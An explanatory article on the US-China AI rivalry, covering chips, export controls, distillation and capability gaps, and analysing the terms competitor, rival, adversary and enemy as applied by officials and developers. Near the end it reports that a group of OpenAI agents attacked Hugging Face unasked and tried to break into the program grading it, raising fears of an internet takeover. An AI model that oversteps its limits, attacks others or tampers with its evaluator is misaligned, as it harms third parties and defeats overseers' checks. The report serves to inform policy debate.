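# Rival AI powers as adversaries, and cooperation on safety between them

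## The rivals, what they compete for, and what safety cooperation means

The United States and China are far ahead of every other country in artificial intelligence (AI). Both are AI powers, meaning states or companies able to build AI systems at or near the most capable level. The handful of companies in each country that build these systems are also AI powers. They compete for users, money and computing chips, and their governments treat the outcome as a matter of national security. Officials and executives on both sides also say that AI could cause harm across borders, and some of them want the two countries to work together to prevent it.

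Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. Their American developers are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. China has large technology companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and startups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu (also called Z.ai). The Chinese companies are inventive but much poorer. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the six leading ones together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

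The two governments shape the competition from outside the laboratories. The US Commerce Department decides which chips can be exported, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests American and Chinese models. The Chinese government promotes AI in factories, hospitals and public services through programmes such as "AI Plus", which Kyle Chan described in testimony to a US congressional committee in April 2026.

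The best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months on an index of general capability from Epoch AI, a research group. The lag has ranged from four to fourteen months, and every model at the top of the index since 2023 has come from the United States.

The gap between American and Chinese models changes with each release. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in a comparison by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that it had dropped to ninth by mid-September because American companies had released newer models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that in late November, Claude Fable 5.2 led the same company's index with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro,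 had 47. It says Chinese models may be up to nine months behind.

Other estimates of the gap differ. Epoch AI compares release dates, but American developers often keep their strongest models in-house for months. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, therefore adds about two months to the measured lead. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, reported in October that the performance gap had shrunk to around 3 percent. A performance gap that small can still mean a lag of months, because a few points near the top of a test can take that long to gain. The figure also fits poorly with Artificial Analysis's scores from seven weeks later, which showed a gap of more than a quarter of the leader's total, although by then new American models had come out and Artificial Analysis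 had changed its tests.

Perceptions match these numbers only loosely. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian observes that Americans kept describing China as catching up during a year when evaluations consistently showed its models behind.

### What they compete for

A developer needs enormous numbers of specialised chips to train a model and run it for users, and the most sought-after chips come from the American company Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The gap between the two countries' leading developers is wider, at about sixteen to one, even counting the capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Chinese chipmakers cannot yet make up the difference. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main one, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing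 power as Nvidia in 2026.

Export controls are legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to a rival. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China and leads a group of countries that withhold the machines for making them. Chinese developers still get chips through smuggling and rental. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total computing power. The uncertainty range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

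Rental is simpler because a Chinese company can pay for time on chips in, say, a Malaysian data centre without any hardware entering China. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against this, as ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reported. Exporters need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company with a Chinese parent more than a set amount of computing power. The rule can also apply to chips already installed in a data centre, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

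Chips matter because developers use them to build models. A lead in models may grow, since developers increasingly use today's models to build the next ones. A developer that is behind can narrow the gap by distillation, in which it sends a stronger model a great many requests, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones.

Companies also use distillation in legitimate work every day. The dispute is over doing it covertly to someone else's model. In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of spreading millions of requests across accounts and proxies to avoid detection. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies called such campaigns the core of the companies' AI strategy and said that Chinese leaders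 tacitly encourage them but do not direct them. Several leading Chinese developers deny that their progress came this way.

The agencies are hardly neutral, but an estimate by the think tank IFP, reported by ChinaTalk, also gives distillation a large role. IFP estimates that America's sixteenfold advantage in computing power should produce a lead of about 13 months, based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past. It then estimates that distillation reduces that lead by about six and a half months, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch AI measures. The evidence for distillation's effect is scarce, and it includes DeepSeek's own distillation experiments. Anthropic says early evidence shows that its new defences cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them.

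The rivals also compete for worldwide adoption, where Chinese developers are stronger. Most American frontier models are closed, so customers can use them only through the developer's service or its partners. Most of the best Chinese models are open-weight, which means their developers publish the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone can download, run and alter it. Releasing models this way has made them popular abroad, including with American companies, but brings in little money. In September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, called for more open American models to counter China.

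The rivalry is most serious in military uses of AI. China's military and security agencies have long sought AI for defence and attack, as Chan testified, and the American military is also investing heavily. Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*, a paper from Donald Trump's first term, warned of a security dilemma, in which one side's precautions make the other feel less safe and push it to arm. Markets can't resolve a general's worry that a foreign model will guide weapons, which is different from a company's worry about losing income to that model.

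### Dangers that both sides could suffer

An AI agent is a system that carries out long tasks on its own. Loss of control means that an agent does things its operators did not intend and cannot stop. A company whose agent gets loose on the internet cannot keep the damage inside one country. This worries people in China as well as the United States. China's leader, Xi Jinping, said in July 2026 that AI must always stay under human control, and the research group Concordia AI finds that concern in China has moved from what AI systems can say to what they can do. Concordia counted about 60% more Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety in April 2026 than in June 2025. But practice lags behind the research. Only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported safety test results with any release over the past year. Those figures appear in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety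 deal with China*, a column by Catherine Thorbecke of Bloomberg.

Cyberattacks are easier to measure. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no defenders, so the result shows a threat to small and weakly protected organisations, but not to well-guarded ones.

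The weaker model may still be harder to deal with. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as an open-weight model and cannot take the weights back. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that another Chinese open-weight model, GLM 5.3, had turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Criminals can use such a model against Chinese computers as easily as against American ones.

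Biological weapons are the danger with the least public evidence. People fear that a model could help someone without expert training make or spread a pathogen, and an epidemic, like a computer virus, would not stop at the border. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, refused fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with. CAISI also noted that people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can bypass its safeguards. Counting refusals shows how little would stop someone from getting answers, but not whether those answers would help them build a weapon.

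### Safety cooperation and verification

Safety cooperation is any joint or agreed parallel effort to reduce the dangers of AI, from shared research to warnings about incidents. Governments that each promise to test new models for the same dangers are cooperating, even if they don't see each other's tests. The joint examination of Kimi K3 was safety cooperation between allies. Between rivals, the most common form so far is talk. Since 2023, Chinese and Western groups have held about a dozen unofficial dialogues, in which scientists, or officials acting in a private capacity, compare their fears and what they are doing about them. Official contact is more limited, though in September 2026 the two governments agreed on a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents.

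Rivals don't need to be friends to cooperate on safety. In a Korea Times column, Thorbecke rejects trust as a basis for talks and asks only that each side see enough of the other's fears and precautions to stop assuming the worst.

A promise to limit or test AI is worth more if the other party can verify it. Verification means checking another party's claims about its AI work without relying on its word. The nearest working example is the enforcement of export controls. US officials suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out computing power, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for its sales records, and the next month Commerce Department agents and Singapore police carried out on-site checks at Megaspeed and questioned the businesswoman Alice Huang, as ABC News reported. The seller's records and the visit to the buyer gave investigators two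 sources besides the company's own account. But they had a friendly government's help, whereas inspectors counting chips in a Chinese or an American data centre would need permission from a rival with its own secrets to protect.

### Three questions about the rivalry

Deciding how to treat a rival AI power raises three questions. What does calling a rival an adversary mean, beyond that the two compete? Can states be adversaries without their people being hostile to one another? And can rivals cooperate on safety while remaining rivals?

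Two American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have already acted as if the answer to the last question were yes. Both restrict access to their products in China and say that national security requires the United States to protect its lead. Both also call for cooperation with China on safety, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Anthropic has argued that acting against distillation and the evasion of export controls could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that slowing AI development worldwide would need China's cooperation.

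The two positions are compatible if a country can withhold chips from a rival and still exchange warnings with it about runaway agents. They conflict if Chinese officials see the offer of safety talks as another way to hold China back. A social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster has already warned that the talks could become that.

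## What the words competitor, rival, adversary and enemy claim

People use the words competitor, rival, adversary and enemy loosely, but each implies a particular claim. Someone who calls a Chinese developer a competitor is talking about a market. Calling it an adversary involves predicting how China would use what the developer builds, and usually asking for a policy that fits the prediction.

A competitor seeks the same prize under rules both sides accept. A rival is a party whose gains one resents or resists, while accepting its right to exist and take part. An adversary is a party one expects to use its gains against one's security, and so tries to hold back as well as outdo. An enemy is a party whose defeat is itself the aim, and against whom one considers using force. Everyday usage is less strict, and "rival" is often a neutral word for anyone in a contest.

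Four questions help to tell the words apart.

| | Does one side lose what the other gains? | Does one accept the other's right to take part? | Does one presume that the other means harm? | Does one contemplate force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitor | Sometimes | Yes | No | No |
| Rival | Often | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Adversary | In matters of security | In some fields only | Yes | As a last resort |
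| Enemy | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The question about gains and losses is the weakest guide to hostility. In a chess final, one player's win is exactly the other's loss, yet the players are only competitors. Two countries at war may both end up poorer, but they are still enemies. People in a contest that one side must lose have a reason to resent each other, but they don't necessarily do so.

Presumed harm matters much more because it changes which policy is sensible. A government that sees a foreign buyer of chips as a competitor lets its companies sell to that buyer. If it thinks the buyer will use the chips to guide missiles, it may block the sale and give up the revenue. The presumption has to be that the other side intends harm, because a careless neighbour can be as dangerous as a hostile one but may respond to warnings and advice.

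Accepting another party's right to take part is a matter of degree. A state can recognise another's borders, trade with it and sit beside it at the United Nations while trying to keep it out of one technology. A state contemplates force, in the sense used here, when it treats an attack as a real option in the dispute at hand. Having a war plan is not enough, since most large militaries have plans for wars that nobody expects.

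### Wendt's enemies, rivals and friends

The best-known attempt to sort relations between states in this way is Alexander Wendt's *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999). International politics is an anarchy, meaning that no central authority stands above the states. Realist scholars hold that anarchy pushes states towards military competition and war, because each has to assume the worst about the others. In the chapter *Three cultures of anarchy*, Wendt replies that anarchy has no logic of its own, and that how states behave depends on whether enemy, rival or friend is the dominant role among them. He calls the resulting systems Hobbesian, Lockean and Kantian, after the philosophers.

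The roles differ in the violence they permit. An enemy may try to take the other's life or liberty, which for a state means conquering or dominating it. Rivals recognise each other's sovereignty as a right and expect not to be conquered, but they may still use force in disputes, including disputes over borders. Friends also have a right to be free from violence in their disputes. Wendt thinks the modern world is mostly Lockean, because states now rarely disappear, small ones thrive, and wars between states are rare and usually limited.

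Wendt's rivals can be more violent than the rivals in the table, since they may shoot at each other over an island without becoming enemies. His scheme has no separate category for adversaries. On his terms, the United States and China are rivals as long as each expects the other to respect its sovereignty, no matter how many chips one withholds from the other.

Very powerful AI could change that classification. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that some writers argue the first country to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could take over the world. A government that believed this, and thought the other side would use the chance, would expect an attack on its liberty. In Wendt's terms it would then have an enemy, even if neither side had used or threatened force.

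For Wendt, a role belongs to the system rather than to a single state. It depends on what each side expects of the other and knows the other expects of it. One government can therefore believe another is its enemy before that is true. If it arms against the other side, the other side may start to act like an enemy.

Wendt also argues that states can share many ideas without cooperating, contrary to a common assumption. Two governments can both understand that each will strike when it gets the chance, and this understanding is as much a shared idea as a treaty is. States may follow such ideas because they are forced to, because doing so serves their interests, or because they have come to believe the ideas are right. Change is hardest in the last case, because hostility has then become part of how a state understands itself.

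At that stage states may even need their enemies, a condition called adversary symbiosis. Arms makers and armed forces benefit from a threat and lobby to keep military spending high. Some scholars have suggested that the American and Soviet militaries shared an interest in prolonging the Cold War for this reason. Leaders can also use an outside danger to hold a country together. Wendt more tentatively adds an idea from psychoanalysis, that people project what they dislike in themselves onto an enemy and attack it there.

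This complicates the definition of an enemy as someone whose defeat is the aim. Unlike a state that wants territory and is satisfied by conquest, a state that has built its identity on the struggle would lose something by winning. In *On Wendt's philosophy*, Hidemi Suganami finds Wendt's wider philosophical argument unconvincing but considers his hypotheses about how states form identities plausible. The three roles don't depend on the philosophy, so they remain useful for sorting cases whether or not Suganami is right about it.

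### Mouffe's adversary is a legitimate opponent

In political theory, "adversary" can be a much friendlier word. The theorist Chantal Mouffe uses it for an opponent inside a democracy, such as a party one wants to beat at the next election. She starts from the premise that politics always involves power and always divides people into "us" and "them", so no society can be free of conflict. The P2P Foundation's *Chantal Mouffe on Deliberative Democracy and Agonistic Pluralism* quotes her as writing that democratic politics should turn "them" from an enemy to destroy into an adversary, "i.e. a legitimate opponent". She calls conflict between enemies antagonism and conflict between adversaries agonism. She builds on the German jurist Carl Schmitt's opposition of friend and enemy.

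Mouffe's adversaries do not have to like each other or reach a consensus. In her essay *Agonistic Democracy and Populism*, in the magazine Electra, she asks them to fight each other's ideas hard but never question each other's right to defend them. She reserves the category of enemy for people who reject the basic rules of pluralist democracy and so cannot take part in the contest.

By the four tests, Mouffe's adversary is a competitor or a rival. Her adversaries accept each other's right to take part and don't presume that the other side threatens their safety. In US security policy, an adversary is a party expected to do harm, which is closer to what Mouffe calls an enemy. A reader who applied her meaning to a Pentagon document would take the word to be much milder than it is.

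Mouffe's distinction also can't simply be transferred from parliaments to states. Parties in a democracy share a constitution, courts and scheduled elections, while the United States and China share only international law and their agreements with each other. Mouffe has nevertheless applied the idea to international politics, in a chapter of *Agonistics* (2013) on democracy in what she calls a multipolar agonistic world.

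### The legal term "foreign adversary"

American law gives the word "adversary" a third meaning, narrower than the political one. The US Commerce Department may intervene in purchases and other dealings in information technology that involve a "foreign adversary". Its rule, part 791 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, carries out an executive order from May 2019.

*Definitions*, in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), defines a foreign adversary as any foreign government or non-government person whose behaviour, in the Secretary of Commerce's judgement, has badly harmed US national security or the safety of US persons. The behaviour must be either serious in itself or part of a pattern over many years. The definition does not require a war or a finding about motive. It covers past conduct, whereas the political sense of adversary concerns what a government will do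 with its gains.

eCFR's *Determination of foreign adversaries* gave the list in August 2026 as China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro. The Secretary can change it without notice or public comment. Maduro's entry shows how slowly a label can follow events, because the United States had captured him on 3 January 2026, as the National Law Review recounts, and he was still on the list seven months later.

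The designation applies "solely for the purposes of" the executive order, this rule and later rules under that order. A parallel rule on sensitive data uses almost the same test of conduct, and adds a risk that the foreign government will exploit Americans' data. eCFR's *Determination of countries of concern* names the same five states and Venezuela, but calls them "countries of concern". The US government evidently didn't need the word "adversary" to restrict dealings with them.

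The rule covers many people and companies as well as the governments on the list. It covers any company that has its headquarters or main place of business in a listed country, or that was set up under that country's laws. It also covers a company anywhere in the world that a listed government, or someone connected with it, can control through shares, board seats or contracts, even if nobody has used that power. Agents and employees of a listed government count too, as do citizens and residents of a listed country, wherever they are, unless they are US citizens or permanent residents.

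This last group includes a Chinese engineer who works in California on a temporary visa, who is legally a person "subject to the jurisdiction or direction of a foreign adversary". The same rule defines a "United States person" to include anyone in the United States, so the engineer is also one of the people whose safety it protects.

Under the procedure that CustomsMobile's *Title 15* reproduces, the department examines technology that persons connected with a foreign adversary have designed, made or supplied, and decides case by case whether it poses an unacceptable risk. The technologies in scope include AI, advanced computing and semiconductors. The parties may respond to the department's initial decision with evidence or proposed safeguards, and the department can then prohibit the deal, allow it, or allow it on conditions. Being connected with a foreign adversary is not an offence, and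 the rule does not ban all business with such persons. An American hospital that bought an AI service from a Chinese company could therefore face a review, but it would not break the law by signing the contract.

By the four tests, the legal term makes a modest claim. It treats past harm as a reason for caution and limits a party's right to take part in one market. It does not provide for the use of force or depend on whether America loses whenever China gains.

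### Race and arms race

"Competitor", "rival", "adversary" and "enemy" describe how parties stand towards each other, while "race" and "arms race" describe what they are doing. In a race, two or more parties try to reach some point first, and they need not dislike or fear one another. In an arms race, each side builds weapons because the other does, and there may be no end point. This happens only if each side worries about how the other might use its weapons, so the two are usually adversaries or enemies.

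The choice of term affects policy. In *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, He and Heeks reviewed 62 academic publications and major policy documents. They found that talk of an "AI arms race" or an "AI cold war", unlike talk of an "AI race" or "AI competition", presents the other state as a threat large enough to justify exceptional measures. "Cold war" also evokes military imagery and the memory of the contest with the Soviet Union.

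People can also talk of a race when none is under way. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, examined the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race to develop AI, including developers cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. In their account, the narrative had some basis in real changes, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and states such as China had announced that they meant to lead the world in AI. To encourage collaboration, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also looked for other ways to describe the rush to build powerful AI.

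Their distinction matters because the rhetoric may not match the facts. Much of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as the most competent people. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, wrote that the rhetoric had moved towards a race but that no race to AGI was yet under way. A year later Rendall and colleagues judged that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. A critic quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls the race between the United States and China largely a fiction and says the actual race is mainly among American companies.

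These are judgements about Chinese intentions, which outsiders can only infer, and a country can race for chips or military systems without racing for AGI. But if the judgements are right, Americans have used the language of an arms race for a contest whose most determined competitors are close to each other in the United States.

Critics of the metaphor also ask what "winning" would mean for a country. Pascal and Hwang (2019) pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* that this is unclear because machine learning is a set of methods for everything from recognising images to composing music. They wanted the United States to lead, but distinguished leading from winning.

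The race to the Moon ended when somebody landed there, but Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that a lead in military AI would be temporary because knowledge spreads. They give the example of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released its first, o1, in September 2024 and kept its methods quiet, yet DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. The only way to win such a contest for good would be to disable the competitor permanently, by conquest, destruction or a credible threat of annihilation. A politician's promise to "win" an arms race therefore treats an adversary as an enemy if taken literally, though the politician may not mean it that way.

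The main objection to this argument is that a lead could keep growing, as models help to build their successors, until nobody else could catch up. That point would be a finish line. Rendall and colleagues think early stages of this process may already be visible in the work that AI coding agents do for developers. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian institute oiip, likewise treats AI as a first-past-the-post contest between the United States and China. Arbel and Tokson reply that returns usually diminish and that the need for chips, factories and electricity would slow a leader down. The record so far supports them, since the gap between the best American and Chinese models has varied since 2023 but has not kept growing. However, people did most of the research for much of that period, so the record may not be a good guide to a time when AI does it.

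Arbel and Tokson also argue that talk of a race can start one by setting off a security dilemma between the two countries. A competitor can then become an adversary without changing its aims. This danger is plausible, but it doesn't prove that the original fear was mistaken, since a government facing a truly hostile rival would also see its fears confirmed.

### Where the tests give mixed answers

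Two American AI developers, for example, are competitors for customers and often rivals for staff. One company's gain in customers is only partly the other's loss, because new people start using AI all the time and many pay for more than one service. Experienced researchers are scarcer, and a company that hires one usually takes that person from another employer. Each company accepts the other's right to operate, and neither considers using force.

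Safety complicates the answer. If one company's leaders believe that another will build a system it cannot control, they have a reason to hold that company back, as they would an adversary, perhaps by asking for regulation. But they fear carelessness and don't expect that company to turn its system on them. Calling the other company an adversary would hide this difference, and also the possibility that the two could reduce the danger by sharing what they know about safety.

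An ally may build its own models to avoid depending on the United States. Its companies may take some business from American ones, which makes them competitors, but the alliance as a whole may still gain from having a second supplier. The ally doesn't presume that Washington means harm or contemplate force. Yet it is preparing for the possibility that Washington will one day cut it off or use the threat to get its way, and people normally take that kind of precaution against an adversary.

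The best explanation is that the ally fears what its friend may do later more than it distrusts its friend now. Governments change, and Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) notes that the Trump administration has repeatedly reversed itself on trade restrictions. Having its own models would not make the ally fully independent, because it would still run them on chips from abroad. The *Great AI Game* paper finds that virtually no state outside the United States and China could secure every layer of AI for itself, whatever it spent, so the choice is between different ways of managing dependence. By Wendt's standard the two countries remain friends, because nobody expects them to settle their disputes by violence.

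The hardest relationship to label is one in which a state refuses to sell chips to another but agrees to warn it of accidents, as the United States now does with China. American chip policy presumes harm, treating a Chinese gain as an American loss and limiting China's right to take part. When the Commerce Department added 80 companies and other organizations to its trade blacklist in March 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025) gave the aim as restricting the Chinese Communist Party's ability to acquire and develop high-performance computing for military use.

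Most of these answers are the opposite when the subject is accidents. If an AI agent escapes its operators in Shanghai, the United States and China are both better off if Washington hears about it early. By agreeing to exchange warnings, the United States also accepts that China will go on building advanced AI. A warning is useful only if the government receiving it can believe the incident was an accident, so on this subject neither government can presume that everything the other does is meant to harm it.

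"Adversary" is still the best single word for how the United States treats China in this case. The United States expects harm from some Chinese gains and tries to prevent those gains, but it does not seek China's defeat as an end in itself. The definition does not rule out an exchange of warnings between them.

China may see the relationship differently. He and Heeks report that its government has called US limits on Chinese companies' access to technology a product of "cold war mentality" and has vowed to counter American "containment". US officials can regard a chip ban as a limited measure against an adversary while Chinese officials see it as a refusal to let China develop at all. Chinese officials would then have reason to think that the United States sees China as an enemy.

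## How governments and AI developers describe their rivals

Officials and executives rarely choose their words for rivals with care. Anthropic, for instance, writes of "competitors" in a paper where it asks Washington to keep advanced chips away from them. A speaker's view of a rival is clearer from what they expect it to do, and what they want done about it, than from the word they use.

### American officials

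The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race". Its first line, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, is that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". The administration largely means commercial dominance. It wants the world to adopt American technology, and plans to achieve this by removing regulation, building AI infrastructure faster and buying more AI for the government, especially the military. David Sacks, who was the White House's AI czar, defined winning as when "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Sacks wants China, as a rival, to end up with little of the market, but his definition doesn't presume that China means harm.

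Vice President JD Vance used harsher language in Paris in February 2025, referring to "hostile foreign adversaries". By calling them "hostile", he made clear that he presumed they meant harm.

In statements from 2026, President Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described AI as a contest in which one side loses what the other gains, but they did not accuse China of anything. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites a September Reuters report in which Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins". *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, reports that Bessent said of a possible Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter". Such language does not reliably indicate hostility. But a government that believes everything depends on a single contest will see any Chinese progress as a danger to the United States and treat China as an adversary, whatever it thinks of Chinese intentions.

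Earlier in the year, Bessent had posted that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting any nation other than the United States "set the global standard". Taken literally, this denies an equal say to Britain and Japan as well as to China, so it is more a claim to leadership than a warning about an adversary. Around the same time, the Wall Street Journal reported that Washington and Beijing were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent in charge.

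President Biden's officials were just as preoccupied with China, but they meant something else by winning. Key members of the administration thought that AGI might arrive soon and that whoever built it first would gain a lasting advantage, so they focused on denying China chips. Several of Trump's officials reject the idea that AGI is near, which strengthens the case for selling chips to China. Nvidia, which wants to sell them, argues that America "wins" by "sharing our technologies with the world". Americans have used the language of a race to argue both for and against export controls, so a speaker's use of the word "race" is little evidence of whether they see an adversary.

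The language also has effects in China. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. Sacks reported that a Chinese participant at one meeting said the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails. This is a single second-hand remark, but it describes an effect that the plan's drafters may not have considered.

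### What Chinese officials imply without naming the United States

Many people believe that Chinese official language is less adversarial than American, and China's economic plans support this view. "AI Plus", the Chinese government's most comprehensive blueprint for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and the country's top planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Neither describes an opponent. In July 2026, Xi Jinping said that AI must always stay under human control, which is a warning about the technology rather than about an opponent.

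Comparing what each government says about the other is fairer than comparing a plan for the domestic economy with an American speech about foreign threats. Chinese officials often accuse the United States without naming it. The foreign ministry complains of "exclusive groupings", and in September 2026 a senior security official wrote of "certain nations". When the subject is technology that foreigners withhold from China, readers can tell which country is meant, because the United States leads the group withholding it. Leaving the name out probably makes diplomacy easier, because an official can criticise American policy one week and meet American officials the next without taking anything back.

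An official who complains of exclusion is accusing the United States of denying China's right to take part, which is a more serious charge than competing hard. The official also presumes that Washington's motive is to keep China down. By the four tests, then, Chinese officials describe the United States as an adversary that treats China as one. In public, they mostly ask for admission and rarely demand that the United States be held back in return. This is weak evidence of milder intentions, because a country that is behind and needs the other side's chips would ask for open access in any case.

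Chinese state newspapers criticize rivals more openly. After Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026, the Global Times wrote that such efforts aimed to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China Daily also attacked the proposal, but the same article urged China and the United States to cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

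Military and security writers use even harsher language. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), strategists in the People's Liberation Army see AI as the means to catch up with the American military and eventually surpass it. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws, to selected partners. A Chinese cybersecurity analyst responded that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted "a fully automatic Gatling gun". Anthropic picked these examples to support its own case, so they don't show how common such language is.

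The common view is therefore right about China's vocabulary and its civilian planning, but wrong about what Chinese officials assume about American motives. In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the analyst Kendra Schaefer argues that China takes the dangers of AI seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. This would explain why Chinese officials warn about both AI and American containment.

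### What the developers write about each other

Anthropic set out its view of China most fully in *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026. The paper describes two ways the world might look in 2028, by which time the company expects AI to be capable of transforming economies and armies.

In the first scenario, Washington has closed the gaps in its export controls and disrupted distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. Chinese companies compete for customers only in a small group of autocracies, and the United States has gained leverage to make Beijing cooperate on AI governance and trade. In the second, Washington has failed to act. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces. Chinese military hackers have broken into more American infrastructure. Cheap Chinese data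 centres, running models good enough for most purposes, have spread through poorer countries.

To bring about the first outcome, Anthropic wants tighter controls on smuggled chips, foreign data centres and chipmaking equipment. It also wants punishment for distillation and government support for American AI exports.

Anthropic directs its concern at the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), expresses deep respect for the Chinese people and the achievements of China's AI community, and hopes for peaceful relations. It also warns that calling the contest a "race" can falsely imply a finish line, although it uses the word elsewhere in the paper. By the four tests, however, Anthropic is describing an adversary. It wants to hold China back because it expects the CCP to use better AI to repress people at home, hack other countries and strengthen its army. In its preferred future, Chinese companies have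 lost most of the world market, so it accepts their right to take part only within narrow limits. "Enemy" would be too strong, since Anthropic mentions American strength as a deterrent and proposes no use of force.

Anthropic also supports talks with Chinese experts about safety, and thinks they are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead. It reasons that a leader has more influence, and that a close race puts companies in both countries under pressure to release models without proper precautions and makes governments reluctant to regulate. On this view, holding China back is a safety measure. A Chinese official could reply that Anthropic is offering cooperation only after China has lost. Anthropic comes close to admitting this when it calls the lead a "fundamental prerequisite" for democracies to get favourable terms from authoritarian states.

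OpenAI has relied more on a contrast between political systems. In its submission for the Trump administration's Action Plan, the company argued that the right policies would let American AI "built on democratic principles" prevail over "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI". Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the submission, including one in every policy proposal. OpenAI used the need to beat China to argue for more data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules on training data. Its language casts China as something between a rival and an adversary, because "authoritarian" suggests harm, but in the passage that Transformer quotes, OpenAI wants to outdo China rather than restrain it.

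Chinese developers are harder to compare, because their best-known remarks concern chips. Anthropic cites executives at leading Chinese developers who worry that a shortage of computing power will leave China further behind. One executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". These remarks sound like a company discussing a better-supplied competitor. But a business that needs American chips and foreign customers has little to gain from calling Americans its adversaries, so the mild tone may be weak evidence of what these executives think.

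### Amodei's two essays

In an essay from before September 2026, Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He thought authoritarian countries would carry on, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop. He later argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow down.

Amodei had changed his mind for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the group tried to break into the program that was grading it. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

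Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Developers in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments where the law hinders such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible".

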